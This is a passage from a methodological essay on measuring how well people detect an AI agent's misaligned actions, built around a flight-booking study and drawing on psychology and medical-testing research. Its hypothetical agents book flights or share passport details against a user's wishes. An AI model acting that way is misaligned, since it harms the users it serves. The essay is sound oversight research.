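In one experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino two bets. The safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both were worth nine chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price they would accept for each bet, players set a higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced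 the long shot higher.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding with stronger incentives and tighter controls, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Slovic's explanation is that a question about money draws attention to amounts of money. In support of this, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when some of the prizes were things like restaurant dinners instead of cash. A traveller might give more weight to the fare when naming a price than when choosing between two flights. The same 6:40 booking could then count as misaligned under one method and acceptable under the other, with no obvious way to decide which answer reflects what she values. In a later book, also titled *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe people as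 building preferences from "whatever cues are available".

An arbitrary cue can change how much people offer to pay. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked whether the students would buy each one for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students had a real chance of buying a product at a price set by the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered about $56 on average for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered about $16.

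In a second experiment, 132 participants heard an unpleasant noise. The researchers then asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. When participants later named their own prices for hearing more of the noise, the first group asked for an average of 40 cents and the second for 60.

Ariely and colleagues argue that people make an arbitrary first judgement and then keep their later answers in line with it. If so, consistent answers within a single session are weak evidence that the participant had the preference before she arrived. A model that fits her choices well is also weak evidence, because the first question could have shaped all of them.

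Researchers disagree about how general this kind of anchoring is. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that the results of one reported failure to replicate the original finding were consistent with it. But the effect tends to disappear when people get the number by rolling dice and can see that it has nothing to do with the price. Some of the business students may have taken the suggested price as a hint about what the product was worth.

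Some preferences are also stable. More than 95% of the business students valued the keyboard above a trackball, whatever their social security number, so they knew which they preferred even if they did not know what it was worth. Strong preferences seem to last longer than weak ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI replies twice, three days apart. They were more likely to favour the same reply again if they had first called it "much better" rather than "slightly better". The sample is very small, but the steadier answers to the easy kidney cases support the same conclusion. Familiarity probably makes preferences more stable too, since anchors have generally moved prices less for ordinary goods than for strange ones such as unpleasant noises.

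The flight study could therefore include only bookings that violate a strong and familiar preference. For example, it might use the 6:40 departure only for people who say they would almost never leave before nine. This would make the answer key more reliable. But those violations are probably the easiest to notice, so the hit rate would not apply to the borderline cases that make up much of everyday oversight.

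### How beliefs about the agent change the answer

People's answers can also change because they learn something about the agent. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), participants compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. The car drove legally in both videos of each pair, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. After attention checks, the analysis included 46 people in each group.

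The people who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). This effect size means that if one person is picked at random from each group, the person who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to have the stronger preference for caution than the weaker one. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no introductory video. The researchers analysed only the answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. The videos could have affected which answers those were, so the estimate is less secure than one based on every answer.

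These participants may not have changed their values, because the researchers had told them that their answers would help to improve the car, and it is reasonable to want a bad driver to go slowly. But the result complicates oversight experiments, which show people an agent making mistakes. A traveller might be happy for an agent she thinks is competent to book a tight connection, then object after watching it confuse two airports. If the researcher recorded her preference only at the start, her later objection would look like a false alarm.

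### When to ask

The researcher must also decide whether to ask about preferences before or after participants review the agent's actions, and either order can distort the results. If she asks first, a participant who has just answered a question about early departures is likely to check the time of the 6:40 booking. Nobody would have reminded the participant in everyday use, so the study would overstate how often people notice such bookings. The question could also create the preference, as the arbitrary prices seem to have done for the business students.

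Asking afterwards avoids the reminder, but by then the agent's choice may have influenced the answer. A participant who accepted the 6:40 flight without noticing the time might decide, when asked, that early flights aren't so bad. Researchers would then count the booking as aligned, and her failure to notice the time wouldn't appear in the results. Or she might be annoyed to discover the time and report a stronger dislike of early flights than she would have the day before. Zhang and colleagues' privacy experiment ran this risk because participants judged the agent's disclosures after reading its reply.

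Ellis and Huang didn't tell participants that their later choices were the benchmark, because participants who knew might have tried to match their own instructions. A detection study could similarly hide the question about departure times among 30 others about travel, or ask it a week in advance. A delay gives people time to forget the question, but also time to change their minds or drop out. In the kidney study, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, but only 404 of them completed three or more sessions.

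The researcher can also measure the distortion by randomly assigning participants to the two orders and showing everyone the same bookings. If 50% of those asked first flag the 6:40 flight, compared with 35% of those asked afterwards, the early question probably raised flagging by about 15 percentage points. If 60% of the first group say they dislike early flights, compared with 45% of the second, reviewing the bookings probably changed some people's answers. These comparisons estimate the average effect of the order but don't show whose answers it changed, so the researcher still couldn't correct any one person's answer key.

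## Scoring detection when the answer key may be wrong

A study of genuine preferences takes its answer key from participants' reports, so the key includes any reporting mistakes. Suppose a participant would refuse a 6:40 a.m. flight but ticks the wrong box when asked about early departures. If the AI books that flight, the researcher records the booking as aligned, and the participant's correct objection counts as a false alarm. An assigned profile avoids this problem, but participants can misread or forget the profile, which distorts their scores in a similar way.

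### Random errors in the key

Let H be the true hit rate and F the true false-alarm rate, both measured against what participants really want. Suppose that half of the bookings are misaligned and that the key mislabels a share e of each half. Suppose also that these errors are independent of participants' responses, so participants judge the mislabelled bookings as well as the others.

Of the bookings labelled misaligned, a share 1 − e really are, and participants flag these at the rate H. The rest are acceptable, and participants flag these at the rate F. The same reasoning applies to the bookings labelled aligned, so

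observed hit rate = (1 − e)H + eF

observed false-alarm rate = (1 − e)F + eH

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

observed difference = (1 − 2e)(H − F)

If the true hit rate (H) is 0.80, the true false-alarm rate (F) is 0.20 and the answer key's error rate (e) is 0.15, the observed hit and false-alarm rates are 0.71 and 0.29. Observed sensitivity (d′) is then 1.11, while true sensitivity is 1.68. If e were 0.5, the key would be no better than chance, and the observed hit and false-alarm rates would be equal however good the participants were.

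An error rate of 15% is realistic. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) cites evidence that people who face the same risky choice twice answer consistently about 75–85% of the time. If each answer has an independent chance e of being wrong, two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so these consistency rates imply that e is between about 8% and 15%.

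### When misaligned actions are rare

Most agents probably get most bookings right, so a realistic study would include few misaligned ones. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 bookings are misaligned and that H, F and e have the same values as before.

| | Labelled misaligned | Labelled aligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Really misaligned** | 85 (68 flagged) | 15 (12 flagged) |
| **Really aligned** | 135 (27 flagged) | 765 (153 flagged) |
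| **Total** | 220 (95 flagged) | 780 (165 flagged) |

Only 85 of the 220 bookings labelled misaligned (39%) really are. The observed hit rate is 43% (95/220) and the false-alarm rate is 21% (165/780), so sensitivity appears to be 0.63, just over a third of its true value.

The cause is the difference in size between the two groups. A 15% error rate among 900 aligned bookings produces 135 wrong labels, which outnumber the 85 correct ones. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) reports that, in general, the bias for a fixed error rate grows as the two classes become less balanced. In simulations in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023), a reference standard that was wrong 18% of the time made a condition with a true prevalence of 1% look more than 18 times as common as it was.

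The observed hit rate in the table depends more on how often people flag acceptable bookings than on how often they catch bad ones, so a worse tool can rank above a better one. Suppose a second tool makes people warier but less accurate, with a true hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40. Its observed hit rate would be 52%, compared with 43% for the better tool.

Even d′ can mislead when the answer key is wrong. Ruth and Omar, the two reviewers from the first section, had the same d′ of 1.81, but Ruth flagged more bookings of both kinds. If they kept their hit and false-alarm rates in this study, Ruth's observed d′ would be 0.57 and Omar's 0.78. Ruth's would fall further because she objects more readily and most of the bookings labelled misaligned are fine.

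The difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate is safer for ranking tools. Errors in the key shrink it by the same factor for everyone, and it is 0.22 for both Ruth and Omar. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) reports a related result by Menon and colleagues about balanced error, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Among measures built from these two rates, only balanced error always has the same best performer under a noisy key as under a correct one. But this makes a comparison of tools reliable only if the key's error rates and the share of misaligned bookings are the same for both tools. If participants report their preferences after using a tool, the tool might affect the key as well as the responses.

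### When the key and the response share errors

The formulas above assume that mistakes in the key are independent of mistakes in the review. This is hard to defend when the same person supplies both. For example, a participant might read "6:40" as evening in both the questionnaire and the agent's log, when the flight leaves in the morning. She says the departure suits her and then accepts the booking, so the study records a correct acceptance of a flight she would have refused if she had understood the time.

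Foody simulated a classifier that judged 1,000 items, 100 of them truly positive, and correctly labeled 80% of the positives and 80% of the negatives. The reference standard mislabeled 10% of each. The classifier's hit rate appeared to be 50% when its errors were independent of the reference standard's, and 94% when it shared all of the standard's errors. Foody also tested a classifier that did no better than a coin toss, so its labels had zero correlation with the truth. When the reference standard had 30% shared error, the correlation between its labels and the classifier's reached 0.65.

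These simulations make the errors either entirely separate or entirely shared, and a real study would usually fall between the two. In medicine, a test and its reference normally share some errors. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) describes a study of a genetic test for whooping cough. The test detected 10 of the 27 patients who had the disease, or 37%. Measured against bacterial culture, the traditional reference, it appeared to detect five of eight, or 62.5%. An infection that is hard to detect by one method is often hard to detect by the other.

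The sharing is even stronger if the response helps determine the key. Kohn and colleagues describe a study in which two cardiologists saw patients' chest X-rays before deciding who had heart failure. The study found that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. A detection study would have the same flaw if the researcher settled doubtful cases by reminding participants what they had flagged and asking whether they stood by it.

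### When misses disappear from the key

If a researcher skips the questionnaire and instead asks at the end whether anything was wrong with the bookings, participants can report only the problems they noticed. If someone overlooked the 6:40 departure, the researcher has no record that it was misaligned. Because misses like this aren't counted, the hit rate could be 100% however poor the tool was.

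Medical researchers call a milder form of this problem verification bias. In *Verification Bias*, Alonzo (2014) gives the example of an invented screening test that detects 80 of the 100 people with a disease. If doctors check everyone who tests positive but only a tenth of those who test negative, they will find about two of the 20 missed cases, and the test will seem to have caught 80 out of 82, or 98%. In a real study of heart scans, doctors followed up 62.5% of the patients with positive scans but only 6.9% of those with negative ones. The scan's apparent hit rate was 74%, which fell to 24% after correcting for the missing checks.

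In the flight study, the researcher could take a random sample of the bookings that participants accepted, point out the details of each one, and ask the participant whether they would take it. In the example with 1,000 bookings, participants accept 740, of which 20 are misaligned. A sample of 74 would contain two of these on average. Multiplying by ten gives 20 misses, which added to the 80 hits makes 100 misaligned bookings and gives the correct hit rate of 80%.

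The estimate could be far off, though, because so few of the accepted bookings are misaligned. There is about a one in eight chance that the sample will contain none of them, which would make the estimated hit rate 100%. Catalog of Bias' *Partial reference bias* suggests random checks of this kind but advises caution about statistical corrections. Pointing out the departure time might also change how a participant feels about it.

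An absence of complaints is very weak evidence that an agent has behaved well. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this argument about automated checkers of AI agents that handle transactions. When a checker misses most failures, a reported failure rate of zero sets no limit on the true rate unless humans have independently checked some of the cases.

### An exact key and a misread profile

With an assigned profile, the researcher knows which bookings are misaligned, but the participant might not. If she misread the profile's line about early departures or forgot it by the twentieth booking, she might see the 6:40 departure time and accept the booking. The researcher would then record a failure to detect misalignment, even though the tool showed the participant everything she needed.

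Suppose that participants have the profile correctly in mind for a share a of their judgements, with hit rate H and false-alarm rate F. For the rest, they flag a share g of bookings regardless of whether they are misaligned. Then

observed hit rate = aH + (1 − a)g

observed false-alarm rate = aF + (1 − a)g

Perception researchers use the same type of model for lapses, moments when an observer stops attending and guesses. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* gives the formula, and *Sit still and pay attention* notes that a lapse can make someone forget what judgement the task requires.

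Let H be 0.80 and F be 0.20 as before. If participants have the profile in mind 70% of the time and otherwise guess evenly, the observed rates are 0.71 and 0.29, the same rates that a 15% error in an elicited key produced. We cannot tell from the scores which problem a study has, or whether it has either, because they would be the same if everyone understood the profile perfectly and the true rates were 0.71 and 0.29.

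This also affects comparisons between tools. Suppose a summary repeats the user's preferences above each booking and raises a from 0.7 to 0.9. The observed hit rate would rise from 71% to 77%, although participants who knew the profile detected no more misaligned bookings than before. A traveller judging by her own wishes would not have to remember a profile, so she might gain nothing from the reminder. But a secretary who books an employer's flights has to remember someone else's wishes, so the six-point gain would be a real benefit.

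People who lose track of a profile may guess, remember it backwards, or fall back on their own taste. Those who remember it backwards will accept the bad bookings and flag the good ones. If this happens in 15% of judgements, the result is the same as a 15% error in the key. Personal taste matches the profile for some people and contradicts it for others.

To estimate comprehension separately, the researcher can add catch trials, which are items so easy that anyone who is paying attention and remembers the profile should get them right. *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes their use in perception experiments, where incorrect answers alone can't show whether someone was attending. In the flight study, a catch trial could state the departure time in one line, with no log to search. If participants flag 85% of the obviously misaligned bookings and 15% of the obviously acceptable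 ones, a is 0.85 − 0.15, or 0.70, and g is 0.15/0.30, or 0.50. The corrected hit rate is then

H = (0.71 − 0.30 × 0.50) / 0.70 = 0.80

This assumes that people remember the profile equally well in easy and hard trials. Catch trials may also remind them of it. A comprehension quiz at the start is less intrusive, but it can't detect later forgetting. The researcher could instead keep the profile on the screen, which nearly eliminates forgetting but turns the task into comparing two pieces of text.

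A study may have both kinds of error if, for example, a researcher interviews real travellers, writes profiles from their answers and asks other people to apply them. If the errors are independent and people guess when they lose track of the profile, the two reductions multiply. With equal numbers of aligned and misaligned bookings, e at 0.15 and a at 0.70, the observed difference between the hit and false-alarm rates would be 49% of the true one.

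### Asking more than once

Errors in an elicited key are harder to estimate, because no preference question is so easy that the researcher knows the right answer in advance. But she can ask the same question twice and see how often the answers differ. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, describes a model for this. Each person has a true preference that stays the same within a block of questions, and each answer has an independent chance e, below one half, of not matching it. If a share r of the repeated pairs disagree, then

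e = ½[1 − √(1 − 2r)]

If 25.5% of pairs disagree, for example, e is 0.15. The model is testable because switches from yes to no should be as common as switches from no to yes. If they aren't, something other than random error is affecting the answers, such as the first question changing people's minds.

The repetitions need to be close enough together that preferences don't change but far enough apart that people don't answer from memory. Birnbaum cites experiments in which some people reversed all 20 choices from one block to another, which is very unlikely to be random error. Over longer periods, real change is harder to rule out. Participants in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) gave the same answers to 80% of items from a general social survey two weeks later, and some of the other 20% could reflect new opinions.

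Repeating a question cannot reveal a misunderstanding that stays the same each time. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a model in which an answer is a stable true value plus random error, so a stable misunderstanding counts as part of the true value.

With an estimate of e, the researcher can work backwards to the true rates. If the key labels m out of n bookings as misaligned, the estimated number that really are is

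(m − en) / (1 − 2e)

In the example with 1,000 bookings, the formula gives (220 − 150)/0.7, or 100 misaligned bookings. Of the 260 bookings that participants flagged, the key labels 95 as misaligned, so the formula gives (95 − 39)/0.7, or 80 that were actually misaligned. The corrected hit rate is 80/100, which matches the true rate.

However, the corrected hit rate depends heavily on e. It would be 64% if the researcher estimated e at 0.12, but an impossible 120% if she estimated it at 0.18. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, found the same weakness when they simulated corrections for medical tests. One method worked well when errors were independent, but it could give impossible results when fewer than 10% of people had the disease. Neither method worked when the test and the reference standard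 had strongly correlated errors.

Correction also makes estimates less precise. In the balanced study, dividing by 0.7 widens the margin of error on the difference between the two rates by 43%, even if e is known exactly. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also account for uncertainty about the error rates. They correct the scores that AI judges give to other models' answers, using a smaller set of answers that humans have also labelled. In one of their examples, they needed about 200 human labels to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. They treat the human labels as correct, which a preference study can't do because its human answers may be wrong.

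The researcher can also use repetition to improve the key itself. If each answer has an independent 15% chance of being wrong, the majority of three answers is wrong only 6% of the time. However, repetition makes the questionnaire longer and draws more attention to early departures before the review begins.

### Leaving out close cases

Dropping the bookings that participants are nearly indifferent about would make the key more reliable, but the hit rate would then apply only to clear cases. The resulting error can be large, even if the researcher chooses which bookings to drop before seeing the responses.

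Suppose that half of the bookings are clear cases, where the key is wrong 5% of the time and the true hit rate is 95%. The other half are close cases, where the key is wrong 25% of the time and the true hit rate is 65%. The true overall hit rate is then 80%. If the false-alarm rate is 20% throughout and half of each group is misaligned, the measured hit rate across all bookings would be about 73%. Excluding the close cases would raise the measured rate to 91%, replacing an underestimate with a larger overestimate.

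Kohn and colleagues describe a possible medical example. Two studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots, with 146 patients in total, found that it detected every clot. A third study, with 183 patients, required a definite answer even when the scan was ambiguous, and found a detection rate of only 70%. Kohn and colleagues suspect that the first two left out ambiguous scans, and they recommend reporting ambiguous results as a separate category. A detection study could similarly report separate flag rates for clear violations, close cases and clearly acceptable bookings. It would give up a single overall score, but readers could see how much the result depends on cases where the key is doubtful.

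### Doing without a perfect key

Latent-class models treat the true status of each booking as unknown and infer it from several imperfect measures. Medical researchers and vets use them when no perfect test for a disease exists. In the flight study, the measures could be a rating, a choice between two flights and the participant's response during the review. If a share π of bookings is misaligned, and measure i has hit rate Hᵢ and false-alarm rate Fᵢ, the probability that all three measures indicate misalignment is

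πH₁H₂H₃ + (1 − π)F₁F₂F₃

Each of the eight possible combinations of yes and no has a similar equation. Their observed frequencies provide seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns.

A researcher with only two measures needs two sets of bookings. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions: the sets must contain different shares of misaligned bookings, the measures must be equally accurate in both sets, and their errors must be independent among bookings with the same true status. One set could come from a careful agent and the other from a careless one. But participants may become more suspicious of the careless agent and flag more of its acceptable bookings, which would violate the assumption of equal accuracy.

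Errors can be correlated however many measures a study uses, because a participant who misunderstands a departure time may do so in every question about it. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four medical tests, two of which had correlated errors, and fitted models that assumed independence. The models typically overestimated the hit rates of the two correlated tests, with a median error of about nine percentage points. Standard checks identified the correlated pair only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly flagged a particular uncorrelated pair 50% to 65% of the time.

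The researcher needs at least one measure that is unlikely to contain the same mistakes the participant makes in the study. Records of the participant's past flight purchases would be a good candidate, because they don't depend on how she reads a questionnaire. They are also imperfect evidence of her preferences, since she may have taken a 6:40 flight only because nothing else was available or her employer was paying.

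## Judging an AI by someone else's preferences

A participant can misapply a profile even after reading it correctly and remembering it. Suppose Priya enjoys early flights and hates stopovers, but under the flight study's profile she must avoid early flights and not mind stopovers.

The participant could take "before nine" to mean the arrival time, or remember that price matters but forget the $60 limit. She also has to set aside her own wishes, or she will accept the 6:40 departure and flag a harmless stopover. Even if she remembers the profile clearly, she must weigh one wish against another, and a 6:40 flight that saves $55 could easily look like a good deal although it is $5 short of the limit. She must also extend the profile to cases it does not mention, such as a 9:15 flight from an airport so far away that catching it means leaving home at five.

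### Judging for someone you know

Much of the evidence on how well people apply another person's preferences comes from medicine. When a patient can't make decisions, a relative often acts as a surrogate and is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. To test surrogates, researchers ask patients which treatments they would want in a hypothetical situation, such as a long coma, and separately ask the surrogates to predict the patients' answers.

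Shalowitz and colleagues (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, combined 16 studies of this type, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment with them.

This figure probably understates how well people could apply a profile. Surrogates have to predict a person's answers from whatever they know about her, and her answers might change from week to week. A participant in the flight study has written instructions, and the researcher scores her against them.

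An accuracy of 68% is also hard to interpret without knowing how predictable the patients were. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared surrogates with a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Knowing the patient gave the surrogates no overall advantage over a rule that ignored individual differences.

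Surrogates can predict most patients' choices correctly and still miss most of the patients who would refuse a treatment. In a study of stroke scenarios, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted whether 200 patients would want a clot-dissolving drug. They were right for 96% of patients, but identified only one of the five who would have refused the drug. Answering yes for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time.

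The closest medical parallel to a written profile is an advance directive, a document in which patients record their treatment wishes. Ditto et al. (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, randomly assigned 401 older patients and their chosen surrogates, mostly spouses and children, to five groups. Surrogates in one group predicted the patient's wishes without a directive. In the other four, they first read a directive the patient had completed, which covered either specific medical scenarios or general values, and in two of these groups they also discussed it with the patient. None of the four versions significantly improved accuracy for any illness or treatment. In pairs where the patient had never written a directive before, discussion made surrogates seem to understand the patient better. These surrogates already knew the patient well, so a document might help a stranger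 more. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people can apply a written statement of wishes just because they have read it and feel they understand it.

Later results vary widely. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies that included patients with dementia or scenarios about it. Median agreement was 71%, and the range was 33% to 100%. The 100% came from a study of 14 pairs. Surrogates who had watched a video of someone with advanced dementia all predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who had heard a verbal description. With so few pairs, this is weak evidence, but it suggests people may need to picture a situation clearly before they can judge it for someone else.

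### Setting aside one's own wishes

Surrogates often assume that the other person shares their preferences. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and predict their partner's. Participants predicted that their partner would decide much as they would. This may be a reasonable guess for couples, who often share views, but it would be wrong for Priya, whose profile contradicts her tastes.

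People might judge slightly better on behalf of someone similar to them. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), annotators tried to identify the emotions authors expressed in their posts. Annotators who were demographically similar to the author identified a median of 60% of those emotions, compared with 56% for other annotators.

People may also be more cautious on another person's behalf. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020), in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, studied 12 couples. Participants gave the lowest chance of success at which they would accept a burdensome treatment for themselves and for their partner. This threshold was about nine percentage points lower for their partner. In interviews, they overwhelmingly said they had meant to follow their partner's wishes, but when they were unsure what these were, they drew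 on other things, including how they would decide for themselves. Priya might likewise flag a tight connection that she would risk on her own trip, even though her profile gives her no reason to object.

Clear instructions probably reduce these problems. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a systematic review in which relatives predicted more accurately when researchers told them to judge as the patient would. It also cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. A flight study should therefore ask "Would this user accept the booking?" rather than "Is this a good booking?", because the second question invites participants to decide what is best for the user.

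### Following written instructions

Researchers who collect labels for AI systems face a choice much like the one between genuine and assigned preferences. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive labelling, where annotators give their own view, from prescriptive labelling, where they apply a view the researcher has written down.

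The researchers had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave their personal opinion, another applied detailed guidelines, and a third received only a short definition of hate speech. The researchers measured agreement within each group with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance. Kappa was 0.20 for personal opinions, 0.78 with detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition. The posts that divided the personal-opinion group also tended to divide the short-definition group, which suggests that people with only a definition fell back on their own views.

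If a profile says only "dislikes early flights", participants might fill the gaps with their own tastes, and the study would then measure those. A detailed profile could largely replace their tastes. Close agreement between participants suggests that they relied on the guidelines rather than their own opinions, but it doesn't prove that they applied the guidelines correctly, since everyone could misread the same line.

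Short descriptions also seem to give people too little information to reliably predict someone's responses. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024), annotators read a description of a person and inferred how that person would respond in particular situations. They were right 63.3% of the time overall, and 71.4% of the time when they were highly certain.

Even with the same written rule, the wording of the question matters. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four codes, covering office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Some participants, who did not know about the rule, said whether each feature was present in an item. The researchers counted a violation if a participant reported any of the three. Other participants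 read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Each code had 2,000 items, and twenty people in each condition labelled each item.

People were less likely to say that an item broke the rule than to report a feature that the rule prohibited. The gap averaged 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 points for clothing and comments. Telling the first group what the judgement was for, such as whether clothes suited an office, did not remove the gap. The choice of question mattered most for disputed items, up to 63% of which received significantly different labels under the two conditions.

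Suppose the flight profile says that the user dislikes tight connections. A researcher might build the answer key by asking people which connections are tight, then ask participants which bookings go against the user's wishes. Participants might report fewer violations than the key contains, and the researcher would record the missing ones as misses even if every participant had read the log perfectly. A rule about departures before nine leaves less room for this, because nobody needs to decide whether a 6:40 departure counts.

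Asking participants for their reasons would help locate mistakes. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each item. Participants could similarly select the line of the profile that a booking violates. If Priya flags a stopover but can't find a line to support her objection, she has probably applied her own taste.

### Teaching people a stipulated objective

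Experiments by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, test more directly whether people can apply an objective that researchers have given them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers infer what people value from their choices between examples of AI behaviour. This inference depends on an assumption about how people turn their values into choices. The researchers tried to make people's choices fit that assumption better.

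The study used a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either event ends the game. An ordinary move subtracts one point, and a move on a brick road subtracts two. Coins add one point and roadblocks subtract one. This scoring system is the game's reward function. Participants learned it from instructions and by driving the van on practice maps, each teaching one or two ideas. They then looked at pairs of short routes and chose between them.

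The researchers tested two ways of choosing between routes. One is to pick the route with the higher score so far, and the other is to pick the route from which the van can still reach the higher final score. For example, if one van collects a coin while driving away from the destination and another drives towards the destination, the first may have a higher score so far, but the second can reach a higher final score.

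In one experiment, the researchers showed the relevant figure beside each route. In another, they taught participants to calculate it and had them practise with feedback. A third used the same training but tested participants in a space-themed game with different rewards. The last changed only the question, for example from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule, first without the intervention and then with it.

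| Intervention | Score so far | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

All participants had learned the scoring system, including those who received no intervention, so knowing what the objective rewards did not by itself determine how they judged the van's behaviour. The flight profile also leaves open how participants should judge the agent. Suppose the agent buys the 9:30 flight for $240 and the fare drops to $150 the next day. The result was bad, but the decision may have been sensible. A researcher who wants participants to judge the decision rather than the result has to tell them so.

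Training and displays brought choices closer to the intended rule, but about a quarter still departed from it when participants played the game they had trained on. These figures exclude participants whom the researchers screened out for scoring too low on a comprehension test or ever preferring a route that hit a sheep to one that did not. The researchers discarded data from 19 of 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the experiment on wording. Without such a check, a detection study would include many people who had not understood the objective, but a strict check would limit its findings to people who were good at learning it.

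Both groups followed their assigned rule about 75% of the time, although one group agreed with its rule less than the other did. On a seven-point scale where 7 meant "always agreed", participants trained to use the score so far rated their agreement at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for those trained to use the best possible final score. This is encouraging for assigned preferences, but each group had only ten people, and following an unconvincing rule about a toy van is probably easier for participants than accepting a flight they would hate.

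In the new game, training on the best possible final score had no effect. Participants in that group found it harder to focus and felt less able to work out the figure than those who had learned the simpler rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, although untrained participants already followed the best-score rule 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement. A complicated profile could similarly tire participants before they judge any bookings.

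### Wishes the profile leaves out

Even a participant who applies a profile perfectly can detect only the violations the researcher thought of. Real travellers have wishes they have never stated and might not think of until an agent goes against them. An agent could book an airline that once lost the user's luggage, or give the user's passport number to an unfamiliar website to save four dollars. If the profile mentions neither, the researcher scores both actions as aligned and counts a participant's objection as a false alarm.

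Patients' written instructions have the same weakness. Shalowitz and colleagues point out that no advance directive, however detailed, gives clear instructions for every medical situation. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* adds that directives often fail to address the circumstances patients actually face.

When the instructions don't cover a case, the person applying them needs another basis for judgement. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that when a patient's records hold no relevant evidence, AI tools for predicting the patient's choices can at best rely on what similar people want. A study participant might do the same, or use her own preferences. Examples of the user's past decisions may help only a little. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), AI models predicted individual people's ratings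 of how harmless a reply was. They were right 50% of the time after seeing eight of that person's own judgements, and 46% after seeing eight of somebody else's.

Leaving out unstated wishes can make people look better at detection than they are. Suppose a traveller would refuse 100 bookings, 60 because they violate a wish she could have written down in advance and 40 because they violate one she had never put into words. If she catches 80% of the first group and 50% of the second, her overall hit rate is 68%. A study that tests only written wishes would report 80%, even if participants applied the profile exactly as well as she applies her own preferences.

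They might also apply it better. A three-line profile works as a checklist, much as a question about early departures would if it were asked just before the review. The labelling experiments support this possibility, because detailed guidelines produced much closer agreement and people reported more violations when asked about specific features. If the checklist raised the hit rate on written wishes to 90%, the study would overstate the true rate by 22 percentage points.

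The bias could also go the other way. Participants might catch only 60% of the written violations if they forgot parts of the profile, confused it with their own tastes, or tried less hard because the trip was imaginary. The study would then understate the true rate by eight points. The direction of the bias depends on how long and clear the profile is, whether it stays on the screen, and how many of the user's real objections it covers.

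### Overseers who act for others

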